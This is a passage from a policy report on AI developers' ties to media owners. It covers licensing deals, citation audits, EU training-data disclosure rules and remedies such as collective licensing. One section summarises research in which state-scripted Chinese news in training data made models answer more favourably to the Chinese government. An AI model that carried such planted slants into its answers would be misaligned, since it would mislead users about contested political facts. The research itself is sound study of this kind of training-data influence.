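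A link's position may matter as much as its presence. Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, reports that publishers with OpenAI licences had a clickthrough rate from ChatGPT almost seven times that of other publishers. The figures came from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers. More prominent links, like those in the "Preferred Publisher" slides, could explain the difference, but readers may also be more willing to click on a famous name.

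Users would probably not punish a developer for favouring a partner. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, studied more than 24,000 conversations on a site where people compare answers from two AI search systems. The systems came from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. News sites received 9% of the 366,000 citations, and a few outlets received most of those. Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited outlets significantly affected users' satisfaction. This fits the earlier calculation, in which favouring partners was profitable because so few users left. However, people judging single answers may care less about sources than people who rely on an assistant for years.

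### Do assistants cite partners correctly?

A licence could also make citations more accurate, since the developer gets articles directly instead of copying web pages. Columbia University's Tow Center tested this in February 2025 with eight AI search tools and 20 publishers. The researchers chose ten articles from each publisher, gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They picked excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a Google search.

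The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Partners' results varied widely:

- *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.
- The *San Francisco Chronicle* belongs to Hearst, an OpenAI partner, and admitted OpenAI's search crawler. ChatGPT identified one of its ten excerpts and gave no web address for that one.
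- The *Texas Tribune* was a Perplexity partner, but for three of its ten excerpts Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites.

Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocked its crawlers and had no deal with it. At that time, a licence was neither needed for a correct citation nor enough to guarantee one. The test covered only ten articles per publisher, and these tools have improved much since. It also measured whether a tool could find a particular article, not how often it would cite a partner's article over a competitor's.

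The errors affect every count of citations. When an assistant cites Yahoo's copy of a *Texas Tribune* story, an audit records a link to Yahoo, so a partner's journalism can influence more answers than the number that link to its site.

### State media in training data

Links provide almost no evidence of what a model learned in training. The most thorough research on whether media control affects training is about governments rather than companies. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Chinese state media affect chatbots made by American companies, which the Chinese government does not directly control.

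They assembled about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that followed a government script, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from 3% to 24%.

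Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, as *New York Times* articles had in Fan and colleagues' experiments. A developer that removed every official Chinese outlet would still keep most of this text.

Unlike CulturaX, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training data are not public. To test whether commercial models had learned from similar text, the researchers gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages.

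The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional Chinese text. They used state-scripted news for one version, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates for a second, and a random sample of Chinese web pages for a third. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did in almost 80% of comparisons. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democratic country.

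The other two collections also made answers more favourable, though less so. Some of the change therefore came from training on more Chinese text of any kind. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese before, and the researchers supplied the 6,400 articles in a concentrated dose. In a commercial training run, the same articles would be mixed with billions of other pages.

Finally, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each was originally in. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that did not concern China. An AI judge found the same tendency in larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

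The pattern extended beyond China. The researchers tested 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. Where the press was less free, models gave answers in the local language that were more favourable to the government than their English answers. This is a correlation, and people who write in a language may think better of their country's government than foreigners do. Together with the training experiment, however, it is strong evidence that control of the media can alter the answers of models that the controller doesn't own. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test and both language comparisons with newer models.

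### How far does the comparison with private owners go?

A private owner, like a state, can change what outlets publish and leave crawlers to carry the text into training data. The Chinese results show that this indirect influence can reach commercial models. Waight and colleagues expect it to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same wording, and uses a language with little other text and few speakers elsewhere. They also found signs of similar influence from public health information about vaccination schedules, so the effect is not limited to propaganda.

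Few private owners meet all those conditions. Sinclair repeats the same commentary on many stations, but in English, where other outlets supply far more text. A company that owned most of the news sites in a small language would come closer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a dataset of 118 million state-media articles, found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. A commercial owner with a comparable share could have a similar effect without any stake in an AI developer.

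States also have powers that private owners lack. The Chinese government can remove criticism from the web and tell thousands of competing newspapers what to print, whereas a newspaper owner can't silence a rival. Governments also usually give their material away, while private publishers increasingly put theirs behind paywalls or block crawlers. State ownership may therefore increase an outlet's presence in training data, while private ownership may reduce it.

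The comparison is weakest for an owner who also controls a developer. China's government influenced ChatGPT and Claude from outside, through text that any company could collect, whereas Musk can decide how many times Grok trains on X's posts. The research on China did not test that kind of control. Such control could have a larger effect because it doesn't depend on how much text the owner can spread across the web.

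Developers can use the same control to reduce an institution's influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the training data and applying extra filters to Russian text on particular topics. The developers justify this partly by citing the European Union's bans on Russian state outlets. They have no competing newspaper to protect, so if an audit found few Russian state outlets in such a model's answers, it would be wrong to attribute this to commercial rivalry.

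### Do models speak better of their own developers?

A model could write favourably about its owner regardless of which sources it uses. A related study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, compared how models from different regions assess political figures. The assessments varied with the developer's region and the language of the question. The study lists several possible causes, including the choice of training data and local rules about what a model may write, and describes them as hard to separate. It did not test how models assess the companies that made them.

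A sound test for favouritism would have to separate it from a tendency to give high ratings in general. Suppose ten models each rate all ten developers for honesty on a scale of 1 to 10. One model gives its own developer 8, while the other nine give that developer an average of 7, so the model looks biased by one point. But if it also rates the other developers 0.6 points higher than the other models do, only 0.4 points are favouritism.

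To test whether a model favours its own developer's products, researchers could describe two assistants without naming them, ask the model which is better, and then repeat the question with the names attached. If the model switches to its developer's product once the names are added, the descriptions cannot explain the switch. Swapping the names between the descriptions would provide a further check.

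Even if a model clearly favoured its owner's or partners' sources, that would not show why. The preference may come from the company's own announcements in the training data, from fine-tuning, or from the system prompt. xAI, for instance, stopped Grok from searching for Musk's posts without retraining the model.

### A study that could settle the question

The audits so far mostly compare partners with other publishers at a single point in time. A better study would follow several hundred outlets, starting before some of them sign licences. Researchers would record the date of each deal and match each partner with an outlet that has not signed but is similar in size, subject matter and language. Each month they would ask several assistants the same questions, including local and specialist ones, only about events that both outlets had covered.

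Invented figures for one pair of newspapers show how the comparison would work. The partner has signed with one developer only.

| Share of answers citing the newspaper | Before the deal | After the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner, on the licensed assistant | 4% | 9% | +5 points |
| Matched newspaper, on the licensed assistant | 4% | 5% | +1 point |
| Partner, on other assistants | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
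| Matched newspaper, on other assistants | 4% | 5% | +1 point |

On the licensed assistant, the partner gained 4 points more than the matched newspaper. It also gained 1 point more on assistants whose developers had no deal with it, perhaps because its journalism improved or it published more. The estimated effect of the licence is the difference:

**(5 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 3 percentage points**

One pair would not be enough, because with 1,000 questions in each round, the margin of error on that 3-point change would be about 4 points, so chance could explain the whole result. With 50 independent pairs, the margin would fall to about half a point. IPPR's 100 questions were enough to detect that the BBC was missing, but too few to detect a change this small.

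Researchers would also need to know when OpenAI's search crawler's access to each outlet changed, because a newspaper may stop blocking the crawler on the day it signs a deal. The study should therefore report separate results for partners whose articles the crawler could already fetch. If those partners also gain, preferential ranking becomes much more likely.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) used a similar method to study a setting Google introduced on 31 August 2026 that lets sites leave AI Overviews. It compared sites that had already blocked Google-Extended with sites that had blocked nothing, before and after that date. When the largest sites' weight was limited, the results showed the blocking sites' citation rate rising by 1.1 points relative to the others. Without that limit, the rate fell by 2.6 points, but the fall almost disappeared once the ten largest sites were removed.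 The blocking sites had also been gaining slightly before the change. A study of licences would face both problems, since a few very large publishers hold many of the deals and may already have been gaining citations when they signed.

To isolate the effect of training, researchers would switch off web search. *Le Monde* would be a good test case. OpenAI stated in *Global news partnerships* that articles from *Le Monde* and the Spanish publisher Prisa would contribute to training its models. *Le Monde* announced its deal on 13 March 2024, and six months later OpenAI had signed no other French publisher, according to *De l'internet à l'IA* (2024). *Le Figaro* did not sign until November 2026, so it could serve as the matched newspaper for more than two years.

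Researchers would collect facts that only one of the two newspapers had reported, preferably in paywalled articles, and ask OpenAI's models about them. They would compare models whose training data ended before March 2024 with later ones. If the later models answered many more questions correctly about *Le Monde*'s facts but not about *Le Figaro*'s, the licence would be the likely reason. Developers withdraw old models, so researchers would have to test each version while it was still available.

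The questions should be open-ended, because capable models can evidently infer a good deal from the wording of multiple-choice questions. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, models without web search chose the right answer 51–61% of the time for events after their training had ended, although random guessing among five options would give 20%. Questions about articles published after the training cut-off would measure how much models infer this way, as newer books did in the O'Reilly test.

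The same design would work less well for owners, because there are so few cases. Researchers could follow CNN's citations after its change of owner in October 2026, or check whether ChatGPT begins to cite TBPN more often than similar programmes, but each would be a single case. A positive result for *Le Monde* would show that the licence changed what the model learned, but not whether OpenAI gave the newspaper extra weight or merely included articles it would otherwise have lacked. OpenAI could answer that by disclosing how many times it trained the model on the archive.

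## What could regulators require, and what has been tried?

OpenAI could reveal how many times it trained its models on *Le Monde*'s archive, but no law requires it to. Regulators could demand more disclosure, or restrict what companies that own both media and AI do with their content. Publishers are also trying to change the market by selling licences collectively.

### What developers must disclose in Europe

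Disclosure rules address hidden favouritism and exclusion. The European Union's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of the model's training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

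Developers report the size of their training text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. They name any public dataset that supplies over 3% of their public data of the same type. What they must reveal about a newspaper depends on how they obtained its text.

| Route | What the developer must reveal |
|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | The newspaper's domain name, if it is in the top 10% by amount collected |
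| Common Crawl | The name of the dataset, but not of the newspaper |
| A licence from the newspaper | That the developer has licensed some text |
| Posts on the developer's own social network | That it trained on user data, with a general description of the service |
| Grounding | Nothing |

The form has no obvious place for articles written by a developer's own journalists. They would probably go under "other sources", which require only a short description.

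The European Commission chose not to require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources in their training data, to protect trade secrets. It asks little about licensed data because rights holders already know about the contracts they signed. That reasoning works for a publisher that signed, but not for a competitor that wants to know whether the developer gives its partners' content extra weight in training.

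Two developers could file identical summaries even if one trained once on the hypothetical 5-billion-token newspaper archive and the other trained on it four times, because the form covers the data as it stands before training begins. The Commission left out grounding because the Act refers only to training, although it acknowledges in a footnote that fetched documents may influence answers significantly. This gap grows as publishers sell more licences for grounding.

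### What the published summaries reveal

Early compliance was poor. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents they did find on up to 242 points. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency. A document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which may not have been meant as an official summary, got 33.3%. In answer to a question about public data, it stated that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

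The summary for Bria 3.2, an image generator trained only on licensed data, scored 87.0% for transparency and 94.7% for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues note that a model of this kind has relatively little to disclose. Getty Images has licensed pictures to the model's developer, Bria, and owns a minority stake in it, according to Digiday, so it would be interesting to know how much of the training data came from Getty. Yet Bria could complete the form perfectly without giving that share or even naming Getty.

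xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) puts the model's text in the top band, above 10 trillion tokens. Posts from X would come under user data, where xAI has to name the service only in general terms. A complete and honest answer would therefore be the same whether X made up 1% of the training run or 40%. The size band helps little either. Kieran Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, found six of eleven models in the top band, including one with only three billion parameters.

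More developers have since published summaries. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, also reports that none of the summaries it assessed mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab gives each model two grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Grok 4.5 has two Cs.

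California's disclosure law, which xAI has sued to block, goes further in requiring developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets and state whether they bought or licensed any. It doesn't require them to disclose weights either.

A stronger rule could require each developer to report what share of the data in its training run, counting text again each time it is repeated, came from sources that it, its owner or its licensing partners control. Developers would object that competitors would copy a mixture that took expensive experiments to find. But publishing a broad range for one group of sources, such as "between 0.1% and 1%", would reveal very little, and the regulator could receive the exact figures in confidence. The regulator would also need the test results that led xAI, for example, to give X a high weight, because that weight might reflect either favouritism or the usefulness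 of the posts.

### A duty to license on equal terms

Disclosure doesn't help a developer that can't get the content. A duty to license would address that by requiring a media owner to offer rivals the same access it gives its own AI business. Because a company doesn't normally charge itself a market price, an outsider has to decide what counts as equal access, as arbitrators could after Comcast took over NBCUniversal.

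American television had a broader version of this duty. The Cable Act of 1992 required cable companies that owned channels to sell them to satellite competitors without discrimination. The rule originally covered only channels delivered by satellite, so Comcast could withhold its Philadelphia sports channel, which it sent over land lines. The Federal Communications Commission later estimated that about 40% fewer households in Philadelphia subscribed to satellite television than it would otherwise have expected. The commission closed the land-line loophole in 2010.

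The Philadelphia case is strong evidence that withholding content can work, but local sport is an extreme example because nobody else can show the same match. Live posts on X are also somewhat hard to replace, but national news in English is not. A duty that covered only content without good substitutes would therefore provide most of the benefit.

Google accepted a comparable duty in 2011, when it bought ITA, a company whose software searched airline fares. The Justice Department required Google to keep licensing the software to competing travel sites for five years, with arbitration if they disagreed over fees. After the duty expired, Google shut down the version that small developers used.

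Owners may invest less in an archive if they have to share it. A reasonable fee from competitors would reduce that risk, though an arbitrator could set the fee too low. Sharing a social network's archive also affects its users. If X had to license its posts to every developer, many more companies would train on them, including companies its users might dislike. Regulators could require licensees to honour users' opt-outs, but a developer can't easily remove a post from a model already trained on it.

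### Banning exclusive data deals

The Cable Act also banned most exclusive contracts between cable companies and the channels they owned. The FCC let that ban lapse in 2012 and now judges such contracts case by case.

A similar ban for AI would affect few deals at present, because exclusive data licences are extremely rare, according to Radsch. It might have applied to Disney's one-year exclusivity promise to OpenAI, but not to Reddit, which shut out other search engines after its Google deal without a known exclusivity clause, or to X, which needs no contract to keep posts for Grok. A ban could even encourage developers to buy publishers, since that would still give them sole use of an archive.

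Exclusive deals can fund content that would not otherwise exist. A developer might finance the scanning of a century of Slovene newspapers if it had exclusive use of them for a year, but not if its competitors got them on the first day. Allowing exclusivity for a limited time would preserve some of that incentive. Regulators could also apply a ban on exclusive deals only to the largest developers, whose deals are most likely to harm competition.

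### Separating engineers from the media business

Separation rules would aim to stop a company from favouring its own newspaper when it trains an AI model. The team that chooses training data would have to judge that newspaper by the same written test as any other, and the newspaper's managers would have no say in how much weight it gets in the data. The newspaper also could not tell its owner what it learned about competing developers. For example, a licence with a rival could reveal which articles the rival's users ask about most, which would be useful to the owner's own assistant.

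Google's purchase of ITA came with a barrier of this kind, to keep travel sites' confidential information away from its travel business. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would not use independent sellers' private data to compete with them. Two years earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon employees used such data despite a company policy against it. So an internal rule is unlikely to be enough without an outside monitor who can inspect the records.

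Nobody appears to have imposed this kind of separation on training data. It would make integration less efficient, because engineers could no longer freely examine the sister company's archive. They could still run tests on it, as long as they recorded the results and offered other publishers the same tests. A harder problem is that one person may control both companies. Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, and a rule that stops their staff from talking to each other wouldn't stop him from giving instructions to both.

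### Blocking or unwinding mergers

Authorities have so far looked more closely at AI companies' ties with computing suppliers than at their ties with media owners. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to provide information. The contracts included rights to a share of revenue, rights to be consulted on decisions, and promises to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

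The FTC staff warned that such partnerships could limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers, make it expensive for developers to change suppliers, and give the investors sensitive information. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they did not examine media ownership. Their method may be more useful here than their findings, because the FTC could use the same kind of orders to find out whether publishers' licences contain undisclosed exclusivity terms or promises of better placement.

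Blocking a merger keeps the outlet and the developer independent only if they were independent before. If an authority had stopped xAI from buying X, Musk would still have controlled both. Barnett's objection to early intervention also applies, since a media company's money might help a new developer enter the market. But if an authority waits, the merger may be harder to undo.

A model keeps what it learned from the outlet even after the outlet and the developer separate. The FTC has occasionally ordered companies to delete models, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about face recognition. Deletion would be a severe penalty for a developer that had obtained its data lawfully. Old mergers are also difficult to undo in court. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's case for making Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

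Requiring companies to sell copies of their data might be simpler. When the publisher Thomson bought Reuters in 2008, the Justice Department made the two companies sell copies of several financial databases so that another company could compete. The merged company kept the originals. This approach would work well for a newspaper's archive, but a copy soon goes out of date and is of little use for grounding AI answers in current news without a continuing feed.

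### Standards for licences

Publishers have tried to solve some of these problems without waiting for regulators. *The Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, *The Telegraph*, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that more than 40 others joined in October, including *The New York Times* and *The Economist*. Tobitt's outlet, Press Gazette, is an associate member.

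According to the Reuters Institute, SPUR is developing common technical standards and a licensing framework, but it doesn't sell licences, and its members may make their own deals. Common terms would make contracts easier to compare and could reduce legal costs for small publishers. But they would not stop a member from favouring a developer its owner has invested in. CMA Media, a founding member, belongs to the French shipping company CMA CGM, which has invested in Mistral.

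Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets websites state licensing terms in a form crawlers can read. A site using robots.txt can mostly just admit or block a crawler, but with RSL it can permit search while refusing training, or allow training for a fee. *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, which the RSL Collective submitted as evidence to a British parliamentary committee, explains that terms can also differ by country and between commercial and educational users. This could help publishers that want to stay in Google Search without supplying its AI features, if Google follows the terms in the file.

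The standard itself does not force developers to comply. However, its supporters include Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver web pages for many sites and can block crawlers. This gives publishers some means of enforcement against crawlers that identify themselves, but very little against Googlebot, which few publishers can realistically block.

### The scheme Yahoo joined

The organisation behind the standard also sells a collective licence. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the organisation became the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) in November 2026, with more than 3,000 media brands and other content owners. Yahoo was its first customer, licensing content for an AI search engine called Scout.

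Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a single revenue-based fee for all the members' content. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, declined to disclose the amount. The ILC divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content Scout uses for grounding, retrieval or display, and whether it credits the publisher. Deck (2026), who excerpted Guaglione's article for Nieman Lab, quotes an example in which using content to check a fact earns less than displaying detailed election results credited to the Associated Press.

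This example of how such a division works uses invented numbers, and the ILC's exact formula may differ. Suppose Yahoo pays $10 million, each displayed and credited use earns four points, each fact check earns one, and all uses in the year total 50 million points.

| Publisher | Use in a year | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 1 million displayed and credited | 4 million | $800,000 |
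| National newspaper | 1 million fact checks | 1 million | $200,000 |
| Local newspaper | 500 displayed and credited | 2,000 | $400 |

Yahoo pays nothing extra for each article, so it has no reason to avoid members' work. The local newspaper gets into the system without hiring a lawyer, but $400 will not pay for any reporting.

Yahoo may have a different reason to favour some sources. It runs its own news and finance sites, and the RSL Collective listed it as both a developer of the standard and a publisher that supported it. If Yahoo also collects money as a member, it gets part of its fee back. In the example, its sites would get $2 million for 10 million points. If Scout shifted another 5 million points to them from other publishers, they would get $3 million. Neither Yahoo nor the ILC has explained how they treat Yahoo's own content. A simple solution would be to leave it out of the division.

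### A wider range of sources, or a sellers' cartel?

Collective licensing could widen the range of sources, because developers rarely negotiate with small publishers. Jia, Oala and colleagues examined 73 public data deals of all kinds in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026). OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of them, 57 had no disclosed price, and only six mentioned sharing revenue with the content's creators. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, has a contract with Bria that members can join without negotiating separately, according to Digiday.

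Competitors who agree on a price are normally breaking competition law. The best-known exception is in American music. The association ASCAP sells a single licence covering its members' songs, and in 1979 the Supreme Court held that such licences are not automatically illegal, partly because no composer could offer the same product alone. Members could also still license their songs individually. A federal decree from 1941, since amended, requires ASCAP to license any applicant and lets a judge set the fee if talks fail.

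Like ASCAP, the ILC sells a single licence to its members' work. Before its launch, the Reuters Institute reported that publishers could withdraw content at any time and opt out of licences with particular AI companies. These freedoms make the scheme less like a cartel, but an owner with a stake in one developer could put its newspaper into the collective and then opt out whenever a competitor bought the licence. To prevent this, a duty to license like ASCAP's, under which every applicant gets the same licence, would need to bind the members as well as the collective.

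In Denmark, nearly all news publishers, including the public broadcaster, bargain through one organisation. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant for extracts in search results, and has agreed with ProRata to create a Danish chatbot that uses only licensed content. But it has no deal with OpenAI, and when collective talks fail, almost every Danish-language news outlet is left without a deal.

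A collective therefore has the most power where its content is hardest to replace, but failed talks also leave the largest gap there. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use, because AI systems need a continuing supply of good material. Compulsory arbitration would let small publishers use some of that power without letting them set the price.

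### Would the fees shut out small developers?

A fee based on revenue is much easier on a new company than a fixed fee. In the earlier example, a $50 million licence cost a start-up $50 for each of its million users. If the start-up had revenue of $5 million and paid 10%, it would pay 50 cents a user. Leeds told Guaglione that the percentage rises as revenue grows, which would help newcomers further.

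Other terms could undo that advantage. The collective's earlier plans included minimum payments, according to Digiday. A minimum of $1 million would take a fifth of the start-up's revenue. Revenue is also hard to define when a company gives its assistant away as part of a larger product. xAI, for instance, includes Grok's features in X, so much of Grok's value may appear as X's advertising or subscription income. Unless the fee covered that income too, an integrated company could pay less than an independent one with the same number of users.

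Expectations of what developers will pay publishers are very high. Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, estimated in November 2026 that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) quotes John Boyden, the RSL collective's head of partnerships, forecasting a "$100 billion opportunity for publishers". By comparison, the disclosed payments in the deals that Jia and colleagues collected totalled $677 million.

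Fees near the top of that range would be hard for a developer that already loses money on each user. Large companies could cover them for years with money from their other businesses, but start-ups usually could not. Developers of free models such as Apertus would owe nothing if the fee were only a percentage of revenue, but they could not afford a substantial minimum fee. RSL lets each publisher decide whether to set easier terms for non-commercial users. Developers that can't pay could still use Common Crawl and other public collections, as long as the law lets them train on that text without permission.
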